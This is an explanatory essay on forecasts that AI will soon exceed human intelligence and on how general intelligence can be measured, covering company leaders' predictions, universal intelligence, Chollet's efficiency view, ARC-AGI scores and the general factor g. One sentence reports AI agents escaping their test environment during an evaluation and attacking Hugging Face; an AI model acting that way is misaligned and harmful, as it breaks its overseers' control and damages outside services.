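# Claims that AI will soon far exceed human intelligence, and how general intelligence can be measured

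## What the claim says and who makes it

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI will soon be much more intelligent than people. Those who gave dates mostly named years between 2027 and 2031. They did not all mean the same thing. Elon Musk has compared AI with the whole human population, while Demis Hassabis compares it with a human mind. Evidence that would settle one comparison may not settle the other.

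Two terms recur in the debate. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), quotes nearly the same wording from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as typical. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by work instead of cognition, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model might meet the first definition but not the second if it matched people on most cognitive tasks one at a time but could not hold down most jobs. *Superintelligence* means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

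Neither term, as people now use it, covers much physical work, so "everything" in these predictions usually excludes jobs such as plumbing. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. The term then came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, by her account.

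The systems that prompt the predictions have changed a lot since 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model plans, uses software tools, checks the results and carries on, alone or in a large team of copies. Agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. AI has also settled mathematical problems that people had failed to resolve for decades. The best models now score near the top on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) that were hard in 2025. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is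 already here*). Models of this generation also still make mistakes on elementary questions.

### What the company leaders predict

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given the most detailed threshold. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it can work unsupervised on tasks that last weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought this could be one or two years away, but said it could also take considerably longer.

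Amodei extrapolates from past progress. For about a decade, adding computing power and training tasks has predictably improved models on nearly every measurable cognitive skill. If that continues, he argues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. He suspects it will happen even sooner, because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on its own successors. "Essentially everything" is a higher bar than "most relevant fields", and he gives a less precise date for it.

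The same month, at Davos, a moderator reminded Amodei of his earlier forecast that a model would reach the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He did not expect the forecast to be "that far off", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. By September he was asking the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his hope of gaining "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". His interest in such a short delay suggests he did not think those levels were decades away.

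Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and recently moved from chief executive to chairman, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity unaided, as Einstein did by 1915.

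Demis Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI moved closer during 2026. At Davos in January, he stood by roughly even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he predicted it for around 2030, give or take a year, and said people would one day see the present as "the foothills of the singularity". By October he expected it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), a report on a Wall Street Journal profile.

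His view of what AI lacks has changed less than his forecast. In January he doubted that models could come up with a new question or theory, which he ranked above solving a problem that somebody else had posed. He named the same gap in a talk at MIT on 3 December, according to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). He said that today's systems cannot put forward a conjecture of the kind Riemann did, and that they are inconsistent and make mistakes on basic problems. His forecast therefore shortened while a main obstacle remained. The two are compatible if he expects the obstacle to be overcome sooner, but the new date then depends on that expectation.

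Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the word "superintelligence" more loosely. He told the German newspaper Die Welt in 2025 that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models able to do things "that we ourselves cannot do". He added that AI that makes scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans would start to feel like superintelligence. That standard is much lower than the usual one, because a system could meet it in a single science while performing very badly in other areas. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both remarks.

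In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human abilities. On another podcast, released on 6 December, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". It is hard to say what would make one of these statements right and the other wrong. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the word has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman set no date on the second podcast, but he spoke of models becoming "much smarter than people" and thought governments would have to limit how far models may surpass people.

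Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, makes the boldest dated claim. On 31 August 2026 he posted that AI will be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", except for tasks that require "shaping atoms". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the post alongside Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised such forecasts, thinks that guess was wrong. He twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply. In the 2024 statement, Musk also expected AI's total "sentient compute" to exceed that of all humans in five years. More recently, he has said that superintelligence could surpass humanity's combined intellect even if there were trillions of people, according to *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*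 (Radar Digital, 2026).

Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, sets the lowest threshold of the five. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He used "AGI" to mean a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

All five have a stake in companies that gain when investors and customers believe them. Hassabis said at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain", and that the public may be picking up on ulterior motives such as raising money. But Amodei and Altman have both called for slowing down or capping the technology, which is not an obvious way to sell it. The conflict of interest is a good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are false.

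### Where the idea comes from

The argument dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make. Amodei gives a version of Good's argument that machines could design better successors when he describes AI that speeds up the making of its successors, now with working software as the example.

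Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea as the "technological singularity" in 1993, as did the inventor Ray Kurzweil in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. They meant a point at which accelerating technological change becomes so rapid and drastic that it transforms human life. The emphasis had shifted from the machine to the pace of change, which may be why Altman can use the word "singularity" without claiming that AI will have any particular ability. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of people and computers around 2045.

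The definition of superintelligence given above is essentially the one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also described stages of machine improvement, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote at length. A machine first roughly matches the human baseline, and later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. If it keeps improving, it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined capability.

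### Four versions of the claim

Put side by side, the old definitions and the new predictions contain at least four different claims.

1. AI will be better than one typical person at most cognitive tasks.
2. AI will be better than the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
3. AI will be better than all of humanity combined.
4. AI will go on growing more intelligent without limit.

Legg's forecast is close to the first claim, though he only requires AI to match humans. Good's machine fits the second, as does Musk's prediction for the end of 2027 if we leave aside the physical world. Amodei's "powerful AI" nearly fits the second too, but his definition covers most relevant fields, not virtually all of them. A year earlier, at Davos in January 2025, he said "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", which is somewhere between the first claim and the second. Hassabis is hard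 to place because he speaks of human-level cognition, which sounds like the first claim, but hardly anyone could pass the Einstein Test.

Musk and Bostrom make the third claim. Amodei comes close to it when he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. Whether that country would outperform the world's eight billion people depends on how one adds up individual abilities. The fourth claim is the natural reading of Good's intelligence explosion, although nobody on this list has explicitly said that there is no ceiling.

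### What kind of scale each version needs

Some of these statements require only a comparison, while others require a number. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished between kinds of measurement scale, which differ in what their numbers mean.

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a marathon, for example, don't show whether the runner in second place was one second behind the winner or ten minutes. Relabeling the places 1, 2, 3 as 1, 50, 900 would preserve the order, so the gaps between the labels mean nothing.

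On an *interval* scale, the differences between values are meaningful, but the zero point is a convention. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and both steps equal 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit these temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of only 1.36. Replacing every value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, preserves all the information in an interval scale. Chess ratings are similar. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win, but a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

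A *ratio* scale has a true zero and allows only a change of unit, from *x* to *ax*. Weight is the usual example. Ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

The claim that an AI is "better at everything" requires very little of this. It only requires comparing the AI's result with the person's on each task. The comparison needs a way to rank results within each task, but no common unit across tasks such as translation and chess. An AI that won every comparison would be better at everything, no matter how anyone weighted the tasks.

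The wording people actually use is softer but harder to test, because it requires more measurement. Testing a claim about "most tasks" requires counting tasks, and the count depends on how they are divided. Writing software could count as one task or forty. Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" describe the size of a gap, so testing them requires at least an interval scale for each task, or a substitute such as how often the AI wins.

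The comparison with all of humanity can mean two things. The first is a contest in which the AI and humanity, organised as well as possible, try to solve the same problem. This is again a task-by-task comparison, and for some tasks the contest has in effect taken place, since an old open problem in mathematics is one that everybody who tried had failed to solve. The second is a comparison with the sum of human intelligence, which requires a quantity that adds up across people. Test scores do not add up in this way, since two people with an IQ of 100 are not the equal of one person with an IQ of 200. Musk's "compute" does add up, if he means calculations per second, and it has a true zero. But it measures hardware, so a building full of chips would get the same score whether its software was good or bad.

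Claims about growth require the most from a measure of intelligence. An exponential curve of AI progress plots intelligence against time, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering. Whether all minds fit into one order is disputed, and an order alone would not be enough. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only rank, so one can respace them to turn any rising curve into a straight line or one that levels off. The claim that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale. "Doubles every year" and "ten times smarter" require a ratio scale, because both assume a meaningful zero point for intelligence.

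One reading of "without limit" is that for every system, it is possible to build a better one. This reading requires only that systems can be ranked. Good's reasoning supports something like it, but doesn't set a minimum size for each improvement. Suppose that intelligence did have an interval scale, and that each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor had improved on the one before. Improvement would then continue forever, but the total gain, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, would never reach 2.

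Company leaders mostly use exact multiples for quantities other than intelligence. Amodei's factor of 10 to 100 is a speed, and his millions of copies are a headcount. Hassabis's favourite comparison, ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the pace, is about effects on society. Speeds and headcounts have true zeros, so "a hundred times faster than a person" is a meaningful statement that can be checked by timing. Altman's "much smarter" can't be tested until someone specifies what to measure.

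## Definitions of intelligence that apply to any system

Comparing an AI with a person requires a definition of intelligence that does not assume a human body or education. Shane Legg of DeepMind and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as how well a system achieves goals across all the situations that a computer could simulate. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) for measuring how efficiently a system learns instead, because enough preparation can make even a stupid system succeed.

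### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever the agent acts on. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. In every environment, the agent acts and gets back an observation and a reward from the environment, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

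Their formula for the agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action, possibly at random.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
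- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Because E is infinite, giving every environment the same positive weight would make the weights add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the choice of weights.

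The formula gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very well in the chess environment. But chess has only a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter reckon that a crude program that only remembers which actions brought rewards would have a higher universal intelligence.

Suppose only two environments exist, with K = 2 and K = 5 and weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A collects a reward of 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second, while agent B collects 0.7 and 0.1. A's score is 0.5/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.156, and B's is 0.7/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.178. B scores higher although it nearly fails in the second environment, because the first counts eight times as much.

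### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, so K must be defined relative to a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. For instance, a very short program describes chess on a machine with a built-in chess command. Another machine could have commands that suit the second environment in the example better than the first, so that their K values are swapped. A would then win, even though the agents would behave exactly as before.

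| | K = 2 and K = 5 | K = 5 and K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (rewards 0.5 and 1.0) | 0.156 | 0.266 |
| Agent B (rewards 0.7 and 0.1) | 0.178 | 0.047 |

By a standard theorem, changing machines changes any K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. Each bit doubles or halves a weight in this sum, so even a few bits matter here, though they would be negligible in measuring how far a large file can be compressed. The swap in the example took only three bits. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the choice was among simple machines.

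Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given machine, can score almost 0 on a different machine while other agents score almost 1.

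The short proof for AIXI uses an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. An agent that starts with AIXI's first action gets no reward, and an agent that starts with any other action always gets full reward. We can choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it receives 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The machine doesn't have to be very unusual. It can run every ordinary program with roughly ten extra bits, since 2^10 is about 1,000.

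Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call their own constructions unnatural. But ruling out unnatural machines requires a definition of a natural one, and they know of none that works. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on a standard computer raises the same problem, because someone must choose the standard computer. The choice of machine probably matters little when one agent is broadly competent and the other is not. It could matter a lot for agents with different strengths, such as a person and a language model, because the weights given to different environments may determine which agent scores higher.

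Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent *dominates* another across all computable environments, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents first choose differently, some environment rewards the seemingly weaker agent's choice and punishes the other. So no AI can be better than humans in every computable environment, and people who predict that AI will be "better at everything" must have a narrower range of tasks in mind.

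Even if everybody agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. To show that a program is the shortest, you have to rule out all shorter ones. Some of those may still be running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure of complexity that also counts running time, and using a random sample of environments instead of all of them. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and warned that doing so "is not straightforward".

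Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on their measure, so it has no human reference point. They wondered whether a human would do much better than some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. Scores cannot exceed 1, so intelligence measured this way could not keep growing exponentially.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem about search seems to show that no general-purpose method can be better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published it in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Take a finite set of options and a finite set of possible values. A problem is a function *f* that gives each option a value. A search algorithm tries options one at a time and sees the value of each. It may use what it has seen to choose the next option, but never tries the same one twice. Then for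 any two such algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any number of tries *m* and any sequence of values *d*:

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂), where both sums run over every possible function *f*

Here P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the probability that algorithm *a* gets exactly the values *d* in its first *m* tries on problem *f*. If every possible problem counts equally, all algorithms, including random search, therefore have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the values they get.

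Three boxes may each contain a prize or be empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever order they choose and however they react to what is in the first box. The contents of one box don't help them predict the next, because for every arrangement with a prize in the next box, there is another that is identical except that this box is empty.

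According to Legg and Hutter, critics such as Edmonds have concluded from the no free lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Under that theorem, all algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem. The mistake is to treat that average as a measure of general ability, when most of the functions it covers have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which does not weight environments equally. Chollet makes a similar point about the real world, where the laws of physics make some problems far more relevant than others.

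The boxes illustrate this reply. Suppose the contents of the left and middle boxes always match, which leaves only four possible arrangements. Opening the left and right boxes finds a prize in three of them, but opening the left and middle boxes finds one in only two, so the first method is now better.

General intelligence needs regularities that a learner can exploit, and similar regularities must occur in many different tasks. A non-uniform draw doesn't guarantee this. If exactly one of the three boxes always held a prize, the draw would be far from uniform, but every order of opening would still do equally well. The world does seem to have the regularities needed, since, as Chollet observes, people evolved to deal with a limited set of problems yet can learn linear algebra and the piano. If the theorem did rule out general intelligence, it would rule it out for people too, so it gives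 no reason to expect machines to stay behind.

The theorem shows that one method can be better than another only relative to some weighting of problems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, which nobody should want to ride in because AIXI starts without any knowledge of Earth. A system built for driving would be much safer, but would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

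Chollet concludes that even human intelligence is general only within a limited scope. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule. People also handle puzzles in two dimensions well, in three dimensions less well, and in four hardly at all. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all minds. He thinks researchers should measure AI on the kinds of tasks people can do. The same idea underlies definitions of AGI based on batteries of human tests.

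### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill in two ways. The first is to write the necessary knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's engineers did. On his view, most of the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to those engineers. The second is to supply so much training data that few new situations differ much from old ones. As an example, he describes a program that finds the most similar recorded situation in a table and repeats the action stored there. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would not cope with situations far from its data.

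Legg and Hutter had also considered a gigantic look-up table and come to the opposite view. They wrote that if it could succeed in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" how inefficient it is.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. If one leaves out some weights, his formula credits a system on each task with

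skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and averages the credits over a chosen scope of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Suppose that two programs start with the same knowledge and both reach expert level at a new game, one after 100 rounds of practice and the other after 10,000. A test of skill would rate them equal, but Chollet's formula would rate the first much higher. The formula relies on program lengths, as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

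The two definitions differ mainly in how they treat prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter give full credit for success that rests on it, while Chollet discounts such success. Legg and Hutter do not count efficient use of computing power, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But their measure does favor fast learners, because slow learners collect less reward along the way.

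In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker likes his definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. The doubt seems reasonable, because whether AI will replace programmers or help someone build a weapon depends on what it can do, however it learned to do it. Learning efficiency matters more for tasks that nobody prepared the system for, and a claim about "virtually all domains" has to include many of those.

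### ARC-AGI

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only elementary knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Developers don't have access to the puzzles used for scoring, so memorising answers should not help.

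AI models scored poorly on the first version of the test for about five years. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. Then a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the preview on the test's public practice puzzles.

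ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* reported that o3 scored 3%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by that December, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency solely by the number of actions a player needs to solve a game on first contact. An AI beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people, on average, over games that are new to it.

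ARC Prize set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). This baseline is higher than the average person's performance because it excludes everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

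When the benchmark launched, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better that spring (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). Six months after launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for the newer models in this table.

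| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | – |

The setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. OpenAI reported in July that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The spring scores may therefore have understated what those models could learn, though nobody has shown by how much.

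Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer. He rejects software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup is useful for comparing models with one another, since all work under the same conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move.

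### What the rapid rise in scores shows

Today's models learn much better than those Chollet criticised in 2019. He thought the deep-learning systems of the time were conceptually similar to his look-up table, though he allowed that their descendants might do better. In an adapted run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because most of the games were not public. ARC Prize found that once a model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games.

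This does not yet make GPT-6 Astra more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. His formula divides by all prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions within a game. It leaves out the model's training, which may include a vast number of other games and puzzles. People also bring years of experience and whatever evolution gave them, and nobody knows how to measure that and the model's training on a common scale. The comparison also depends on which resource one counts. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game.

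The test is also narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Results from ARC Prize's annual contest support this warning. Contestants' programs must run offline on limited hardware, yet according to Faisal, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard by combining an openly available model with extensive engineering, including agents that write and test candidate programs and a component that revises their answers. Its score therefore partly reflects the intelligence of its engineers, as Deep Blue's chess results did.

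A score also does not show differences in efficiency, which Chollet set out to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program without any neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It is far less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra but might compare much better on cost per puzzle.

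The starting scores are low partly because ARC Prize designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A test built around the weaknesses of current models will begin with low scores even if those models are close to human level at most other things. The near-zero scores of March 2026 were therefore poor evidence that human-level AI was far away.

The high scores do not prove AGI either. OpenAI announced the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI. Its definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are a small sample of those skills. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result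 impressive but expects many failures on open-ended tasks.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Low scores at launch will provide little information, since ARC Prize looks for tasks that models fail. How long the scores stay low should be more informative. They stayed low for about five years on the first version, about a year and a half on the second, and less than six months on the third, using the adapted setup.

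## The general factor in people and in AI models

Legg, Hutter and Chollet each began with a definition of intelligence and then looked for ways to measure it. Psychologists have mostly worked in the opposite direction. They gave people many different tests, found that those who did well on one tended to do well on the others, and calculated one number that captures much of what the tests have in common. They call it the *general factor*, or *g*, and IQ scores are estimates of it. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same statistical methods to AI models and have usually found an even stronger general factor, but they disagree about what it means.

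### From many tests to one number

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Researchers have since found that mental tests nearly always correlate positively, in many populations and with many kinds of test.

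Spearman invented factor analysis to summarise such correlations. Its simplest relative, principal component analysis, works as follows.

1. Rescale the scores on each test so that their average is 0 and their variance, a measure of spread, is 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the test-takers out as much as possible, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance is its *eigenvalue*.
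4. Divide the eigenvalue by the number of tests. Since each test has a variance of 1, this gives the share of the total variance that the first component explains.

Suppose four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. Because the correlations are all equal, the first component gives each test the same weight, 1/2. The sum of the four scores has a variance of 10, which is 4 for the tests themselves plus 0.5 for each of the 12 ordered pairs. Weighting each test by 1/2 divides this variance by 4, so the first component has an eigenvalue of 2.5 and explains 2.5/4 = 62.5% of the variance. If the tests did not correlate at all, every component would have an eigenvalue of 1, and the first would still explain 25%.

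The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the number of tests. If *n* tests all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 62.5% for four tests and 52.5% for twenty.

Factor analysis proper splits each score into a part due to shared factors and a part peculiar to the test. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. Loadings of about 0.71 on all four tests reproduce the correlations of 0.5, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. The factor then explains 50% of the variance, less than the first component, because the component also includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. In people, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

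The resulting score shows only how a person compares with other people. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, at 15. The intervals between scores depend on that convention, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

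### What g might be

Spearman thought that all mental work draws on a common "mental energy". Later psychologists proposed that g comes from processing speed or a particular network in the brain. On all these accounts, g is a real cause inside each person, and some people have more of it than others.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different mental tests could correlate without a single underlying cause, g. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and that each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. People with a high g would have many of the small abilities.

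Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed that abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary, for instance, learns more from reading, and what she learns helps her reason. In a simplified version of their model, each ability's final level equals its natural limit plus a fraction of the final level of every other ability. If there are four abilities with unrelated natural limits and the fraction is 16%, the final levels will correlate at about 0.5.

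All three accounts can therefore produce the correlations among the four tests in the example. Factor analysis uses only these correlations, so whichever account is true, it returns the same first component, which explains 62.5% of the variance. Training experiments might show which account is true. If abilities help each other grow, training one should gradually improve the rest. If tests share small abilities, training for one test should help most with the tests that overlap with it. If the tests have a common cause, training for one test without changing that cause should not improve scores on the others.

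Krakauer calls the statistical pattern psychometric g, and a single capacity that would explain it psychological g. The pattern is about as well established as anything in psychology, but the capacity remains a hypothesis. The pattern can be compared to a share index, which summarises how a stock market is doing but doesn't make the individual shares go up.

### Multiple intelligences and the hierarchy of abilities

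Howard Gardner argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. His evidence included brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and prodigies who excel in a single field. He thought a general factor appears in IQ scores because the tests mostly measure language and logic.

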